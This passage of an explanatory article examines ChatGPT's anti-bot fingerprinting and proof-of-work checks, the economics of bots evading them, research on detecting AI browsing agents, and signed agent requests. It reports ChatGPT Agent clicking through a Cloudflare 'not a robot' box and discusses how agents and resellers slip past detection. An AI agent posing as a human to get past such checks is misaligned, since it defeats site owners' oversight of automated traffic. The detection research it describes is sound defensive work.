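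The defender was right that a finding, such as the names of browser functions in a decoded program, can be true even if it is unsurprising or an AI wrote the prose around it. But other readers in the thread found doubtful statements, including the headless-browser example. One questioned Buchodi's explanation that the edge data catches bots that bypass Cloudflare and contact ChatGPT's servers directly. This reader would be "very surprised" if OpenAI left those servers open to the internet, and if they are closed, no bots can reach them that way.

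These problems all concern Buchodi's explanations of what the checks are for, or the wording of the title. Nobody in the thread showed that any of the named properties was missing from the programs. Whether a person or an AI wrote the prose, readers can reasonably trust the list of properties more than the explanations.

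## Whether such checks still stop bots

The fingerprinting program can't make automation impossible, because it runs on a computer that the visitor controls. ChatGPT's server receives only what that computer sends back. In principle, other software can send anything a genuine browser sends, and a bot operator can also use a genuine browser.

A check can still make automation expensive, as CAPTCHAs were meant to. An operator spends *F* working out how to get past a check, and must spend it again when the check changes. Each message also costs *c* in computing, accounts and internet addresses. If the operator sends *N* messages before the next change, the average cost per message is *F*/*N* + *c*.

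If *F* is $5,000 of a programmer's time, it adds 5 cents to each message when spread over 100,000 messages, and 0.02 cents when spread over 25 million. A reseller at the discounts Lenhard described could charge roughly 0.02 cents for an answer officially priced at 1 cent. The same check could therefore put a small operator out of business but have little effect on a large one.

### What a running page costs a bot

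A script that sends requests without a browser costs almost nothing to run, but it has no application state to report. Its operator can study ChatGPT's application and imitate that data, but this raises *F*, and the work has to be repeated when OpenAI changes the page. Or the operator can run a browser, which raises *c*.

Software that operates a real browser gets the application state automatically. The graphics chip, fonts and screen are also real, at least in the sense that the browser has them.

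Using a browser still costs money. At the illustrative price used earlier, a million messages that each occupy a browser for ten seconds would cost about $111. The real figure could be lower, because a browser that stays open only has to start the application once. Even so, a bare script could send the same messages for a tiny fraction of that amount.

Headless browsers use fewer resources, but more sites block them. In *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann report that 15.2% of the sites they tested blocked headless Chromium, a version of the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. Between 6.8% and 7.2% blocked the other browser set-ups. Detection therefore makes a measurable difference, though about 85% of sites did not block even the headless browser.

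### The price of a proof of work

Most of the proof-of-work puzzles that Buchodi timed took browsers less than 5 milliseconds to solve. If every puzzle took the full 5 milliseconds, solving the puzzles for a million messages would take about 83 minutes on one processor core, or just over five minutes on 16 cores. At 4 cents per core-hour, that would cost less than 6 cents.

Even if the slower 28% of puzzles took 50 milliseconds each, the total would still be only about 4.9 hours of computation, or 20 cents.

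The proof-of-work computation does almost nothing to deter resellers. A puzzle would have to keep a core busy for 18 seconds to cost as much as the 0.02 cents a reseller might charge. OpenAI can't make the puzzle harder for bots alone, so ordinary users would face the same delay with every message, and people with old phones would wait longer.

The puzzle limits how fast a single machine can flood the service, since a core that needs 5 milliseconds per message can prepare no more than 200 a second. The browser details that ChatGPT collects alongside the puzzle are probably more useful to OpenAI.

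### How AI agents fare

In July 2025, users saw OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites on a user's behalf, click through Cloudflare's "I am not a robot" box. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies this as a hazard because it could lead to harm but had not yet done so. This one episode does not show how often agents pass such checks.

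Roundtable's undated *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares how well five systems detected a mix of bots that included AI agents. Roundtable sells one of the five, Proof of Human, which came first, detecting over 86% of bots. Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, a service that recognises devices, came last. Scores ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable tested ordinary Turnstile, not ChatGPT's checks, which also include the Signal Orchestrator and the search for application state.

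Each detection system was tested on 150 bot sessions, split equally among simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. The scores combine all three kinds, so they don't show how many of the AI agents each system caught. A system that caught every simple script and nothing else would score 33%, which was the lowest score in the test. Roundtable attributes the low scores to reliance on device and network traits, since the better systems also analysed behaviour. It says these traits can expose traditional bots that use fake browsers but are much less effective against AI agents that use real ones.

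Roundtable acknowledges that it did not measure how often the systems mistook people for bots. This is a serious omission, because a system that labelled every visitor a bot would have scored 100%. It also did not try to defeat the systems, so a determined operator might do better than the off-the-shelf bots Roundtable used.

The most informative study, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), comes from the University of California, Davis, and its data and code are public. The researchers built a website that recorded visitors' browser traits and behaviour. Seven AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, each made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on the site, and the researchers then trained a program to tell the students and the seven agents apart.

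They scored the program with F1, which combines how often its labels are right with what share of each kind of visitor it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Data the program used | Familiar tasks | Task missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

The agents' behaviour distinguished them from people. Their pointers jumped to each target instead of moving across the page, and they pasted text or typed with much shorter and more regular gaps between keystrokes than people do. ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified its computer as a Mac while using a keyboard shortcut from Windows and Linux. The Signal Orchestrator records typing and pointer movement, so it is probably better at detecting current AI agents than the longer list of device traits that attracted most of the attention.

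The low score for browser traits is harder to apply to ChatGPT. Many of the errors came from confusing one agent with another, which would hardly matter to a site that only checks whether a visitor is human. The students also used their own computers, so the study couldn't show how often a person and an agent on similar machines would look alike.

Behavioural detection also needs time. Wang and colleagues found that their program's accuracy levelled off after about one minute when it used both kinds of data, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Someone can open ChatGPT, paste a question and submit it in a few seconds.

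The researchers set aside about a fifth of their 546 human sessions, or roughly 109, for testing. Even with a perfect score on 109 independent sessions, the true error rate could be nearly 3%. The students were all undergraduates at one university, and their typing may be a poor guide to the input of people who dictate messages or use special devices.

In a separate test, the researchers switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably stopped it because it identified itself. The test did not include Turnstile or Cloudflare's paid bot management, but it shows that a site gains little by blocking only the bots that identify themselves.

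AI agents may not be the main threat to ChatGPT, however. An agent needs a model to choose each click, so a reseller who used one to get cheap ChatGPT answers would be paying for one model's output to get another's. Because ChatGPT's page rarely changes between messages, a fixed script that operates a real browser can do the job for less. Agents make more sense for occasional tasks that vary, such as opening accounts, but they can get stuck on those too. The Claude model in Schneier's example ran out of time on a picture puzzle.

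Website operators can't count the bots they miss. Fortune (2026) notes that detection systems measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern. A fall in detected bots can therefore mean that a check has driven bots away or that more of them now pass it.

### Rules that keep changing

Cloudflare aims to reduce *N*, the number of messages a bot operator can send before having to rebuild. On 31 August 2026 it announced Adaptive Intelligence, a detection engine that learns continuously from traffic across its network. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), Cloudflare argues that fixed rules have favoured attackers, who could work out how to pass them and then reuse the method with little effort. The company wants to replace them with narrow, disposable rules.

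In the earlier example, a $5,000 investment added 0.02 cents to each of 25 million messages. If the operator could send only a million before the rules changed, the same investment would add half a cent to each, far more than the reseller could charge for the answer. Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, made the same case with fewer numbers in PYMNTS's *Cloudflare’s Adaptive Intelligence Makes Cyber Attacks Too Expensive for Fraudsters*, which quotes the company describing "a moving target".

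Cloudflare launched only part of this plan in August. Customers first received a model that retrains more often, as Cloudflare's documentation also records. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026) describes an engine that writes and discards rules during an attack, but Cloudflare's own announcement presents those rules as a later step.

Whether the plan works depends partly on *F*. If AI coding models can repair a bot in minutes, frequent rule changes will cost its operator much less. Frequent changes may also harm ordinary users. If a rule wrongly blocks a small browser but lasts only a few hours, the browser's maker has little time to discover and report the problem.

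ChatGPT could benefit from Adaptive Intelligence without any change to the fingerprinting program. Adaptive Intelligence is part of Bot Management, the Cloudflare service that scores visitors, and one user's ChatGPT logs contained such a score.

OpenAI could also use the same tactic and change its checks, because ChatGPT's server sends a new program with every message. It apparently did not do so in Buchodi's sample, where the disguise changed each time but the list of properties stayed the same. A new disguise alone does little to stop an operator who has already automated the decoding.

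Cloudflare is also paying more attention to behaviour. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes Precursor, a system that runs in the visitor's browser and continuously looks for subtle signs of non-human activity. The results from Davis suggest this approach is promising against today's agents, which did not try to move or type like people. Wang and colleagues expect agents to behave more like people as they improve.

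### Agents that identify themselves

Some operators want websites to recognise their agents and let them in, so they have no reason to disguise them. A name alone doesn't prove an agent's identity, since any bot can use the name ChatGPT. Web Bot Auth, an emerging method for identifying bots, adds a cryptographic signature that others can't forge.

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, examined a signed request that ChatGPT's agent had sent to his website. Together with OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website operators, it shows how verification works:

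1. OpenAI creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. When the agent requests a page, OpenAI's software uses the private key to sign a short text. This contains the website's name, the page's path, the type of request and the address of the agent's operator, along with an expiry time and a random value meant for one use.
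3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which give the operator's address, the list of signed parts and the signature.
4. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, obtains the public key from OpenAI's address.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature with the public key. The test fails if someone has altered a signed part or used a different private key.
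6. It checks that the signature has not expired. If it keeps a record of the random values, it can also reject a copy of an earlier request.
7. The website then applies its owner's rule for that agent, such as allowing or blocking it.

In Willison's example, only the signature, which was valid for one hour, firmly tied the request to OpenAI. The request also shows why ordinary labels are unreliable, because one line identified the browser as Chrome on a Mac and another listed the operating system as Linux.

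Site owners don't have to build any of this themselves. OpenAI says Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel, which host, deliver or protect websites, verify the signatures automatically.

This also suggests that Cloudflare may have recognised the agent in the 2025 checkbox episode and let it through, rather than mistaking it for a person. Willison found signatures on the agent's requests about a week after the news reports.

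The method identifies only agents that choose to sign their requests. A missing signature does not show whether the sender is a bot, because ordinary people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Wang and colleagues list four agents that did not take part, including the one in Atlas, OpenAI's own browser. Agents that do take part can still decide which requests to sign. A reseller secretly automating ChatGPT has a strong incentive to send unsigned requests and look like an ordinary person using a browser.

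A signature also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a user can ask a properly signed agent to post spam. Cloudflare says its newer directory, BotBase, can track bad bots as well as good ones, and that it will withdraw an agent's verified status if the agent abuses the network's trust. That gives operators such as OpenAI a reason to prevent abuse, but it doesn't deter anonymous bots, which have no verified status.

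Websites would gain more if ordinary browsers could also offer trustworthy evidence about their users without identifying them. Cloudflare is working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on a protocol to combat bots, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). The group plans to submit the protocol as a standard and hopes it will reduce the need for CAPTCHAs.

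### Did publishing the analysis weaken the checks?

Publishing the analysis arguably weakened the check. Obfuscation protects a check by making people spend time decoding it, and Buchodi did much of that work and published the results. A bot operator who had never thought of application state could learn from the post that ChatGPT looks for it. By this reasoning, publication lowered *F* in the cost formula.

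But the post probably saved the most capable operators very little work. ChatGPT sends the programs to every visitor, and an outsider working alone decoded them, so a business with thousands of accounts could presumably have done the same. Operators who already ran the application in a real browser didn't need the list. Those who could use the findings but lacked the skill to produce them had the most to gain.

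The post also doesn't explain how the server weighs the results, which is what an operator would most like to know. OpenAI can change the checks at any time, and a published list may then mislead the people relying on it.

Defenders of publication can appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Signed requests, whose workings are public, meet that standard, but the fingerprinting program can't because it has no secret key. Secrecy is therefore more useful to OpenAI than to the designer of a good cipher, but OpenAI should also expect it to fail from time to time.

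Measuring the effect of Buchodi's post would require comparing the share of bots that got through before and after 29 March 2026, with the checks otherwise unchanged. The post contains no such comparison, and MyNameIsNickT's comments date from the same day, too early to show any effect. OpenAI later reported a marked rise in bans of coordinated accounts over the summer, but large distillation campaigns and closer monitoring could explain that rise even if the post had no effect. Brotzky found Sentinel still running in July, so OpenAI had not abandoned the system, though it may have changed what the system checks.
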